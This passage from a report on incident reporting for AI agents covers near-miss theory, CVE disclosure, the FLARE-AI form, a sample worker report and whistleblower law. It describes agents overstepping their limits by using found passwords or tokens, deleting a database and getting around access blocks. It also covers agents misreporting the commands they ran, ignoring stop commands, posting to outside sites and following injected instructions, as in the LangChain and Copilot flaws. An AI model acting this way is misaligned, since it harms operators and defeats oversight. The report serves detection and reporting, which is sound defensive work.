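Seferian and colleagues identify two premises behind incident reporting. One is that people who saw an event can describe conditions that everyone would otherwise soon forget. The other is that many near misses precede a serious accident and share its causes. If the second premise were false, studying near misses would do little to prevent accidents.

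The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In the 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 similar accidents causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Later safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle and often concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

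Critics have disputed both Heinrich's ratio and the conclusion drawn from it. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. There is also no reason one ratio should apply to every workplace, and small events may have different causes from large ones. BP took its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its Texas City refinery was safe, but preventing slips and cuts had done little to reduce the risk of an explosion like the one that killed 15 people there in 2005.

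Another weakness of a ratio taken from reports is that it depends partly on who is reporting. In the English data, 70.3% of reports described no harm and 0.9% described severe harm or death, a ratio of about 78 to one. Pharmacy reports were far more likely than others to describe harmless events, and doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths. If doctors reported more often, the ratio would change even if the hospital were no more dangerous.

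In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf distinguished the idea that near misses and accidents share causes from the idea that they occur in a fixed ratio. They tested the first idea with records from British railways and found that most types of cause appeared in similar proportions in near misses, events that caused damage, and events that injured or killed people. They considered this qualified support for shared causes. The United and TWA flights are an unusually clear example, since the same misunderstanding at the same place led to different outcomes.

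A made-up example shows why the distinction matters for agents. Suppose a firm's staff report 900 near misses in a year. In 890 of them, an agent chose the wrong colleague's address for an internal message, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. In the other 10, an agent used a credential that could delete live data, and each had a one in 10 chance. The expected number of disasters is 890 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.1, or about 1.09. If the firm eliminated every address mistake, near misses would fall by about 99%, but the expected number of disasters would fall by only about 8%.

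A near miss is a useful clue to how something worse could happen, but the number of near misses is a poor guide to how likely that is. An investigator should look for the few reports of events that could have ended very badly, even when other reports are far more common.

### Does reporting itself reduce harm?

No study has clearly shown that incident reporting makes patients safer. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a 2022 article on openness after medical errors, says that reviews have consistently found little evidence that existing reporting systems have made patients safer or changed hospitals' culture as intended. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* observed in 2018 that England's system had collected more than 4 million reports in about 15 years, against roughly 1.25 million in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It found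 little evidence that this reporting had made care safer.

The inspector general's two samples are also discouraging, with no sign of a large benefit from reporting. Doctors found 302 harmful events among 780 patients in 2008 and 299 among 770 patients in 2018, about 39 per hundred patients both times. Hospitals had reporting systems throughout. The comparison doesn't test the effect of reporting, though, because patients, treatments and definitions of harm may all have changed.

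Aviation's record looks much better. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but over the same period airlines also got more reliable engines, better navigation, collision warnings and new methods of crew training. ASRS covered the whole country from the start, so there was no similar group of airlines without it for comparison. Individual corrections such as the one to the Gipper charts show that reports can remove a hazard, but not how many accidents the system has prevented.

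Report counts can't show whether a reporting program works. A fair test needs a comparison group and a measure of harm that doesn't depend on reporting, such as a review of patients' records. Few researchers have had both. An operator of agents could run such a test fairly cheaply by introducing a reporting program in a randomly chosen half of its departments and having reviewers read a random sample of traces from every department.

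Reporting may still be useful despite the lack of proof. Many hospitals never investigated most of their reports, and collecting reports without acting on them is unlikely to reduce harm. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that a form and a database will help much by themselves, but it does not establish how much a well-run system can achieve.

### When the error is an agent's

ASRS depends on people's memories. Only the pilot can explain why a wrong turn seemed right at the time, and a frightened pilot may say nothing. An agent's trace often survives, though it is not always accurate, so an employee only needs to report enough for an investigator to find the right trace: which agent behaved oddly, when, and what seemed wrong.

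People are involved in almost everything an agent does, so fear of blame may discourage reporting even though the agent itself needs no immunity. If the manufacturer's accounts agent emails suppliers' bank details to a stranger, the engineer who let it send mail outside the company or the supervisor who approved the message may hesitate to report the mistake. There is little direct research on how this fear affects reports about agents, but the hospital evidence suggests taking it seriously.

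Marx's three categories fit these cases quite well. The supervisor may have clicked "approve" on the wrong message, which is a slip. If the whole department approves messages without reading them, the supervisor has a risky habit, and the firm should ask whether it has given people more approvals than anyone could read. An engineer who switched off a permission check to save time despite a clear warning may have been reckless. Without these distinctions, a firm may discipline whoever clicked last and leave the agent's excessive access in place.

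Confidentiality is harder to provide for AI agent incidents than in aviation. NASA can remove a name and destroy the original form, but a trace may record who gave the agent its task and who approved each step. Investigators need those details. An independent team could restrict who sees them, as Macrae recommends for hospital reports. But in a small department, colleagues will often guess who was involved.

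The FAA's waiver is a more useful model for firms than NASA's secrecy, because a pilot who files within ten days keeps the protection even if the FAA discovers the violation independently. A firm could make a similar promise to an engineer who reports a mistaken permission, whether or not a monitor has already flagged it, with similar exceptions for deliberate acts. Ten days would be much too long for a firm to wait, however, because the agents at OpenAI read hundreds of stored secrets within hours of an alert.

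## What software vulnerability disclosure offers, and where agents differ

A flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of companies, most of which could never find it themselves. Over about three decades, the software industry has developed ways for whoever finds such a flaw to warn first the people who can fix it and then everyone else, while helping attackers as little as possible. Agents that share a model raise a similar problem, because behavior that one firm sees may also occur at others. But software disclosure depends on the flaw being in a particular piece of code, which is often not the case with unexpected agent behavior.

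### How a software flaw becomes public

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and delays publication while the supplier prepares a fix. The delay is limited because a supplier with no deadline may never act. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally published after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team after 90. CERT/CC can also act as a neutral go-between when a supplier doesn't answer or when a flaw affects several suppliers. Governments now promote the practice, and in July 2026 CISA, the NSA and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued guidance on running disclosure programs, according to *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026).

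The flaw also needs a shared name. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2023-29374, that supplier notices, scanning tools and news articles can all use. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs the program with funding from CISA. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than 530 organizations can assign identifiers. Many are suppliers that cover their own products, and a few "last resort" authorities handle flaws that no other organization covers.

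Speakers at a July 2026 forum noted that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists but not how urgently anyone should fix it, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). Users can judge urgency with other tools. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as scores and lists of affected products. CISA also keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers have already used, and in 2021 it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix those flaws by set dates. Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so this catalog is often a better guide to what to fix first than the full CVE list.

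### A prompt-injection flaw and its score

CVE-2023-29374 is a prompt-injection flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications and agents on language models. One LangChain component answered math questions by having a model write Python code and then running whatever the model wrote. An attacker who could put text into the question could make the component run malicious code.

The flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1. The first part of the score measures the possible damage. An attacker could read data, change it and shut the system down, and a "high" rating for each of these has a value of 0.56:

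impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The second part measures how easy the attack is. The attacker can work over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and doesn't depend on another person's action (0.85):

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The two parts add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8, in the "critical" range.

This flaw is well suited to software vulnerability disclosure. It is in one component, in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131, so a firm could check its version number to see whether it was exposed. The developers could also fix it without changing any model, by replacing the part that ran arbitrary code with one that only does arithmetic.

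CVSS has only two levels for how dependable an attack is, so the score doesn't show how often an attack works, which matters for agents. If success depended on conditions outside the attacker's control, the value of 0.77 would fall to 0.44 and the total to 8.1. An injection that worked one time in three and another that worked one time in 1,000 could both score 8.1.

### Too many reports for the reviewers

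The CVE program published 48,171 identifiers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By mid-September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 for the year, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. AI tools that find flaws are driving much of the increase.

NIST's database fell behind before most of this growth. It built up a backlog in early 2024 and never cleared it, although staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. On April 15, 2026, NIST began adding details only to flaws that meet its priority criteria and moved the backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). It also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the organization that assigned the identifier has supplied one.

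The program's funding has also been fragile. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's $57.8 million contract one day before it was due to expire, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). The extension ran only to March 2026, but in January the program's board heard that operations would continue well beyond then. Congress has since considered a proposal to give the program a firmer legal basis, and officials have warned against rules that would make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

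In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the CVE program's records and governance. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found specialists sympathetic but doubtful. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, said the plan did nothing about the growing share of records that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. As of late 2026, the program is running and funded, but its records vary in quality and NIST checks a smaller share of them than before.

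At the July forum, some participants described ten times as many reports as before. Many were duplicates, and some cited files that didn't exist. Obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but polished reports could still be wrong and took longer to dismiss. Participants said that deciding which reports were real had become the main bottleneck. AI helped with drafting and analysis, but not enough to offset the extra volume. One speaker, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, warned that models tend to exaggerate severity when asked directly for a score, and do better when they assess each CVSS component separately.

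A shared system for agent behavior could quickly run into the same trouble, since firms can use AI to search their traces and write up whatever it finds. Hospitals collected more reports than they could investigate even when people had to write every one. Whoever sets up such a system would need to fund reviewers from the start, preferably from more than one source.

### Flaws and incidents

Software vulnerability disclosure could handle only part of the Artifactory incident. OpenAI had an established way to report the flaw in the package store to JFrog, which could issue a fix. But OpenAI had no comparable way to tell other companies that its agents tended to look for ways out of their test environment, although those companies' agents might do the same.

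Someone reporting the behavior first has to separate it from the event in which it appeared. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a single event, and one flaw can cause many incidents or exist for years without causing any.

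At PocketOS, for example, the incident was the deletion of the database, and the two flaws behind it were a stray access token and an agent that would use it. PocketOS could remove the token, but other firms using the same model would still be exposed to the agent's behavior. Employees usually see an incident or a near miss, and an investigator has to infer the flaw from the trace. Customers who lost data need to hear about the incident, while the model's developer and other operators mainly need to know about the flaw.

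Longpre and colleagues also define "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security specialists say "vulnerability".

### A flaw with no code to patch

Suppose the manufacturer's accounts agent can't open a payment file. It finds the finance director's password in an old spreadsheet, logs in with it and finishes the job. Nobody told it to use the password, and no outsider was involved. It does something like this once in every 1,000 runs.

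| | LangChain flaw | Tendency to use found credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What an identifier would name | A component, in versions up to 0.0.131 | A behavior of a model, given certain instructions and access |
| Who can act | LangChain's developers | The model's developer, the maker of the agent software, and every operator |
| Evidence that it exists | One working attack | A trace, and a count over many runs |
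| CVSS score | 9.8 | None that makes sense |
| Evidence of a fix | The attack fails on the new version | A lower rate over a large number of runs |

The model's developer would probably begin by trying to reproduce the behavior. If it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the developer has about a 2% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A customer with 10,000 runs a day would see it about 10 times a day. A rule that rejects any report the recipient can't reproduce would therefore reject many correct ones.

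Showing that the developer has fixed the problem is even harder, because there is no faulty line of code to replace. The developer can retrain the model or change its standing instructions, but this may only make the problem rarer. When OpenAI reworded instructions that had encouraged its coding agents to work around restrictions, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. For a behavior that originally occurred in about one in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs without a recurrence after the change would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. The developer would need about 30,000 such runs to show that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000.

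The behavior may also change before anyone finishes testing it. Most businesses reach models through an online service whose version they can't see, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and a problem may be impossible to reproduce after the provider changes something. An unannounced update could make the agent use found passwords more or less often. A record of the behavior would need to include the model's name and the dates of the runs, and someone would have to repeat the test after major updates. If anyone can download the model, a corrected version won't help operators who keep using their old copies.

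The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) doesn't help much because most of its exploitability measures describe an attacker, and here there isn't one. An analyst could treat the agent as the attacker, but would then have to say what access it needed, which depends on what each firm gave it. The same tendency would therefore get different scores at different firms. Each firm still has to rank its own cases, so it needs another method.

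Other parts of the system carry over better. A shared identifier would let two firms establish that they had seen the same behavior without exchanging traces that contain private data. Someone would have to decide when two behaviors are similar enough to share an identifier, which is harder than comparing lines of code. A neutral coordinator could be more useful for agents than for ordinary software, because agents on different vendors' models may behave the same way and no vendor has much reason to warn the others. A short list of behaviors confirmed in real operations, like CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, could help firms decide what to guard against first.

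Delaying publication suits some agent flaws and not others. When the flaw is in a tool like LangChain, a delay protects users while the developers prepare a patch. When the flaw is an agent's tendency to use passwords it finds, operators can protect themselves immediately by searching for stray credentials, which is also the remedy in the PocketOS case. Keeping that tendency secret for 45 or 90 days would mostly keep this advice from operators.

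### Which AI flaws can get a CVE identifier

CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. The CVE program's AI working group has drafted a guide on when flaws in AI systems qualify, according to CVE Board minutes. The guide covers prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

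NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should not get CVE identifiers at all. NVIDIA says hostile prompts, poisoned training data and data leaks may look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in this position, but its reading of the rules is reasonable. The found-password case fits the definition even less well than NVIDIA's examples, because nobody exploited anything. CERT/CC's form accepts reports about any vendor's system, including AI systems, but it too is only for vulnerabilities.

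Prompt-injection flaws in products do get CVE identifiers, but a model's tendencies generally don't. In 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that let an outsider extract data through its Copilot assistant by sending an email. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) is a large-scale analysis of AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025. Longpre and colleagues say that the CVE list contains only two entries related to machine learning, one of them the LangChain flaw, but that count is too low on any ordinary reading.

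Cybersecurity Dive reports that the CVE Program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for an initial six months. A participating company has to supply reproducible evidence, have a person check the finding and tell the supplier first. If the supplier can't assign identifiers itself, the company may do so after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. The pilot covers software flaws that the companies' AI discovers. It gives them no way to register what their own agents do wrong, and few of the agents' behavioral tendencies would meet its requirements for evidence and affected versions.

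### FLARE-AI's attempt at a common form

Some researchers have been trying to build a separate route for reporting AI flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others, covers how people outside an AI company should report flaws in general-purpose AI. It counts safety problems and other unwanted effects as flaws, as well as security problems. Many of the same researchers based FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form released in mid-2026, on this broad idea of a flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the form as the result of two years of work, which also included arguing for legal protection for good-faith researchers and testing flaw reporting at the hacker conference DEF CON.

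Before building their form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, CISA and the AI Incident Database. They examined these systems' forms mostly in the second half of 2025, so some details may have changed.

| What the audit compared | Result across the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Allow anonymous reports | 3 |
| Have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with others | 8 |
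| Offer a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Total number of fields | From 7 (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE's form for attacks on AI) |

Most forms asked for the name of the model but not its version or how the person had accessed it, although developers said they needed both. Only Google and CERT/CC asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how fast a recipient has to act. Eight systems had some process for sharing, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. According to Zhu and colleagues, someone who wanted to warn a dozen organizations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

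The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. People who file reports wanted a short form, and people who receive them wanted more detail. To serve both groups, FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields but requires only six, and it shows only the questions that apply. The first two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers are used to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, so the reporter doesn't have to know the terms. A third question identifies child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead.

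An investigator at the manufacturer could use the form for the found-password case. The optional fields have room for steps to reproduce the behavior, statistics on how often it occurs, and a session identifier, which would help the developer find its own logs. But the required fields don't cover the agent's tools and permissions, so the investigator would have to put them in the description. Without them, the developer may not understand how the agent could log in as the finance director.

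At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and it suggests recipients based on the report's contents. If the report names a particular model, the suggestions include its developer along with relevant coordinators and databases. The reporter decides who gets the report. In principle, one submission could reach several AI developers, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database.

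Very few organizations receive reports this way so far. The form launched on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration that delivered reports to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them. Zhu and colleagues don't say exactly how many organizations took part or how many reports were sent. For other recipients, the form produces a list and a file that the reporter can send. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

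FLARE-AI is also meant for a later stage, when a firm has looked into an event and wants to tell the model's developer and others about the flaw behind it. Most employees who notice something wrong, such as an odd email, would first need a simpler way to tell someone at their own company.

### Does publishing a behavioral flaw help attackers?

Published details of an ordinary software vulnerability become less useful to attackers as customers install the patch. A behavioral flaw in an agent, however, may have no dependable fix. If someone publishes the wording of a hidden instruction that makes agents forward supplier lists, attackers could use it for months, perhaps against several vendors' models. A large collection of unfixed flaws would also be worth stealing, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

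Longpre and colleagues reply that FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports and lets the reporter control who receives them. That makes FLARE-AI a poor target, but the recipients still have to store the reports, so part of the risk moves to them. They also cite research showing that outside disclosure has improved security and made companies release patches much faster. This is good evidence that disclosure helps with flaws like LangChain's. It is weaker evidence for a tendency that the developer may not know how to remove, even under public pressure.

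A better argument is that flaws often can't be kept secret. Longpre and colleagues note that people already post many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on social media, partly because they don't know where else to report them. Unlike a social media post, a private channel with a deadline gives vendors some warning.

Publishing a flaw may help attackers even if the flaw itself involves no attacker. Someone who knows that agents use credentials they find could plant one that logs the agent in to an outside account, then collect whatever the agent saves there. A general warning about found credentials still helps operators more than attackers, because operators can act on it the same day. Most operators could do little with the exact text of an injection that works on several models, but attackers could use it immediately, so it should go privately to the affected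 vendors first, and to other operators, if at all, through a confidential exchange.

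## What workers should report, and to whom

An employee who sees an agent do something odd may have only a minute to report it and may not know how the agent works. Unlike the FLARE-AI form, a form for ordinary staff should cover only what an investigator needs and can't get from the company's systems.

### The causes an investigator looks for

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. It divides causes into three categories.

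System factors are part of the agent and stay the same from task to task. They include its training data, the methods used to adjust the model, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, which is the code that passes material between the model and its tools. A fault in any of them can affect every copy of the agent. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI thought that several training changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

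Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information involved in a particular use. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's past orders before giving advice. The agent sometimes reaches a limit on lookups and gives generic advice instead.

An agent makes a cognitive error when it fails to notice something, misunderstands it, makes a poor decision or carries out a decision badly. A coding agent adding card payments to a website might overlook existing code or not understand that a subscription charges the customer repeatedly. It could also build its own card form when a safer one was available, or leave out the code that handles errors. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behavior and do not assume that agents think like people.

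### Who has the information

Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and tool details to identify the cause. The logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. The documentation covers the exact model version and recent changes. The tool details include what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access and what errors occurred. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the system to rerun the event.

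| Information | What a worker can supply | What software must capture |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The task and the approximate time | Prompts, files read, reasoning, actions, results and exact times |
| System documentation and access | Usually only the agent's name | Model version, settings and recent changes |
| Tool details | Accounts and permissions the worker gave the agent, and settings on the worker's own computer | Tools, versions, permissions, credentials used and errors |
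| Business context | What the agent should have done, and what effects followed | Very little |

Ezell and colleagues say that users may know which permissions they granted and how they set up their machines. The rest of the division is inferred from their list, which does not include the last row.

Software can supply a trace only if someone has kept it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. A firm that relied on the developer's copy might discover an error at the end of a quarter, after the trace had been deleted. Firms should therefore keep their own logs, and filing a report should automatically stop the deletion of the relevant trace.

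### Describing behavior without explaining it

Workers should report what they saw and leave the diagnosis to others, because even specialists often can't identify a cause from the outside. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an emailed instruction extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot. Public information showed how the attack got in, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's reasoning to find out.

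A clerk usually has even less information. If the form required a cause, the clerk might guess wrong and send the report to the wrong team, or give up on filing. SAFE, a framework for pooling reports between firms (not the hospitals' SAFE Loop), likewise does not make reporting depend on the agent's intent.

The report form can include an optional field for possible causes, as long as investigators treat the answer as a lead to check. Workers sometimes know the cause, as when an engineer remembers giving the agent the wrong permission that morning. The form can also ask what the agent should have done, because answering doesn't require a diagnosis and often only the worker knows.

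### Eight behaviors to report

Most employees will find it easier to recognize specific behaviors than to apply a definition of "anomalous". The list below draws mainly on the incidents and tests in earlier sections.

| Behavior | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Using access it was not given | PocketOS's coding agent found a token in an unrelated file and deleted a database with it | Real incidents |
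| Acting outside the task | An assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list | Real incidents |
| Getting around a block | A coding agent at OpenAI was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction | Monitoring records |
| Hiding or misreporting what it did | Agents ran one command while appearing to run another | METR's study of OpenAI's traces |
| Contacting outsiders | A model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police | Real incidents |
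| Resisting a stop | An agent reportedly kept trying to delete emails after its user told it to stop | One press-reported case; deliberate resistance at work is inferred |
| Following instructions found in a document | An email made Copilot reveal private data | Security research |
| Changing abruptly after an update | A payments agent that always asked for approval stops asking | Inferred from a chatbot, GPT-4o |

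These sources show that most of the behaviors occur, but nobody appears to have tested whether giving staff this list would improve reporting.

Workers should report failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an agent continued after a stop command, they don't need to establish that it "resisted", since a command that never reached the agent would look the same to them and be just as urgent. They may not know that an agent was updated, so the form should ask whether it has started behaving differently.

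### How low to set the threshold

A low reporting threshold makes sense because early signs of a problem often do little harm. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had posted messages on several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the wiki posts would fall below the European Union's threshold for a serious incident. But the posts showed that agents were using outside sites to communicate, which an operator would want to know even if they damaged nothing.

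The argument against this is that reviewers can fall behind. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people already have to sort and check large numbers of automated alerts, and staff reports would add to the queue. If 2,000 employees each filed one report a month, a 10-minute first look at each report would take about 333 hours a month, which is the work of a little over two full-time reviewers. If each report took 80 minutes, as in the doctor's estimate for hospitals, the firm would need about 18 reviewers.

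A firm can use the same figures to judge when a low reporting threshold is worth the cost. At $60 an hour, a 10-minute look at a report costs $10, and 80 minutes of full handling costs $80. If one report in 5,000 allowed the firm to prevent a $100,000 loss, the average report would be worth $20. That would justify a quick look at every report, but not full handling. The firm would get this benefit only if someone read the important report in time to prevent the loss.

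A firm can therefore ask workers to report any of the eight behaviors, even if no harm resulted, and give each report a brief first review. Clumsy drafts and wrong answers that someone corrected before use can go to the ordinary feedback channel. Software can group repeats of a known event so that reviewers see one case with a count. If the queue still grows too long, the firm should hire reviewers or openly narrow the list of behaviors to report, because staff who suspect that nobody reads their reports will probably stop sending them.

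### A sample report

Suppose the manufacturer's finance agent is preparing the October accounts. The payroll system denies it access, so it signs in as an employee, J. Osei, and finishes the accounts. A clerk notices salary figures in the finished workbook and files this report.

| Field | Entry | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and time | 1187; November 3, 2026, 9:40 a.m. | Automatic |
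| Agent and model | Month-end accounts agent, with the exact model version | Automatic |
| Trace | Link to the session; deletion suspended | Automatic |
| Permitted access | General ledger and bank statements; no payroll access | Automatic |
| Logged events | 8:55, payroll access refused. 8:56, agent opened handover notes in a shared folder. 8:57, payroll sign-in as J. Osei from the agent's server. 8:59, 212 salary records copied to a workbook | Automatic |
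| Reporter | Accounts clerk; name visible only to the reporting team | Automatic |
| What did you see? | "The accounts workbook has everyone's salaries in it. Payroll shows a login by Osei this morning, but Osei is on leave." | Worker |
| What should have happened? | "The agent should have told me it couldn't get into payroll." | Worker |
| Who or what could this affect? | "The whole finance team can open the workbook." | Worker |
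| Is it still happening? | "The job is finished, but the agent runs again at 2 p.m." | Worker |
| What have you done? | "I told my supervisor. I haven't changed or deleted anything." | Worker |
| Possible cause (optional) | "Osei's password might be in the handover notes." | Worker |

The clerk could fill in these fields in a few minutes. The most useful detail is that Osei was on leave, because the payroll system had recorded what looked like a normal sign-in.

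The report leaves several explanations open, and the clerk doesn't have to choose between them. Osei's notes may have told a human colleague to use the password, and the agent may have taken this as permission. The agent may instead have looked for a way past the refusal, or an outsider may have planted an instruction in the notes. In the framework's terms, the exposed password is a contextual factor, misreading the notes would be a cognitive error, and a trained tendency to finish tasks regardless of the consequences would be a system factor.

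Traces can contain false results, as some did at OpenAI. The automatic entries should therefore come, where possible, from systems the agent can't alter, such as the payroll system's log.

### Where a report should go

A button in the agent's interface is the easiest way to report for someone who is using the agent at the time, and it can attach the session automatically. OpenAI's feedback form similarly lets users include a conversation ID, which Ezell and colleagues say the company can use to find the logs. The agent shouldn't be able to block or edit reports sent through the button. The firm also needs an ordinary web form for people who see only the effects of an agent's work, and for staff whose agents run overnight with no interface open.

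The security desk should take urgent cases by phone at any hour. The finance case is urgent because a password is exposed and the agent will run again that afternoon. Security staff may lose interest once they learn that the activity came from the company's own agent, as may have happened at OpenAI on June 27. The company should instruct them not to close a case for that reason.

An anonymous route helps people who fear a manager's reaction, but it conflicts with automatic capture because a link to the session would usually identify the person who was using the agent. The anonymous form therefore has to omit the link and ask only for the agent's name and the approximate time. Even these details may identify someone in a small department, so the firm should warn reporters. It can also give them a code that lets them read questions and replies without revealing who they are.

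Agents can also file reports. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, but nobody heard about it. A reporting tool would let an agent alert someone at that point. In the finance case, the agent could have reported the refusal and waited for permission. Operators would have to test how reliably their agents use the tool, and they should not treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing happened. They would also have to group repeated reports so that a fleet of agents doesn't flood the queue.

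Reports from every route should go into one log, reviewed by people who do not answer to whoever is responsible for the agent's deadlines. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats alleging that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the executives who received the warning had the power to act on it but also had a schedule to protect.

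### Keeping traces private

A trace can contain customers' details, salaries and whatever an employee typed. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting only a redacted extract in the report and keeping the full log for investigators who need it. In the finance case, attaching the whole trace would reveal the salaries to everyone who read the report. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on re-identifying people in data that organizations had tried to protect.

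Traces also show how employees work, including how quickly they approve an agent's actions. Staff may avoid the report button if they think a manager will use the trace to judge their performance. A firm could reasonably bar that use, allow only investigators to open traces, and record who opens each one.

Deleting traces quickly protects privacy but can leave investigators without evidence they need. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that the operator can extend if an investigation requires it. They also recommend storing traces longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions. Privacy law may set further limits.

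### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the best-known AI whistleblower law in the United States, would not help the clerk. Signed in September 2025, it covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known examples in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI.

The act, as published on FindLaw, bars these developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing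 evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

The protection is narrow even at those companies. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. "Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI finds it unclear how many staff that includes. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes such late amendments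 for narrowing who qualifies.

LawAI also points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section. This is a particular problem for early reports, which often rest on little evidence.

The clerk might have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. A report of exposed salaries might qualify, but a report of an odd event that broke no law would not. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) supports a federal bill that would protect AI employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public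 safety or national security, even if no law was broken. In August 2026 the bill and a nearly identical amendment to the annual defense bill were still proposals. Most reports of odd agent behavior would probably not meet that standard either, so staff will depend largely on their employer's promises.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

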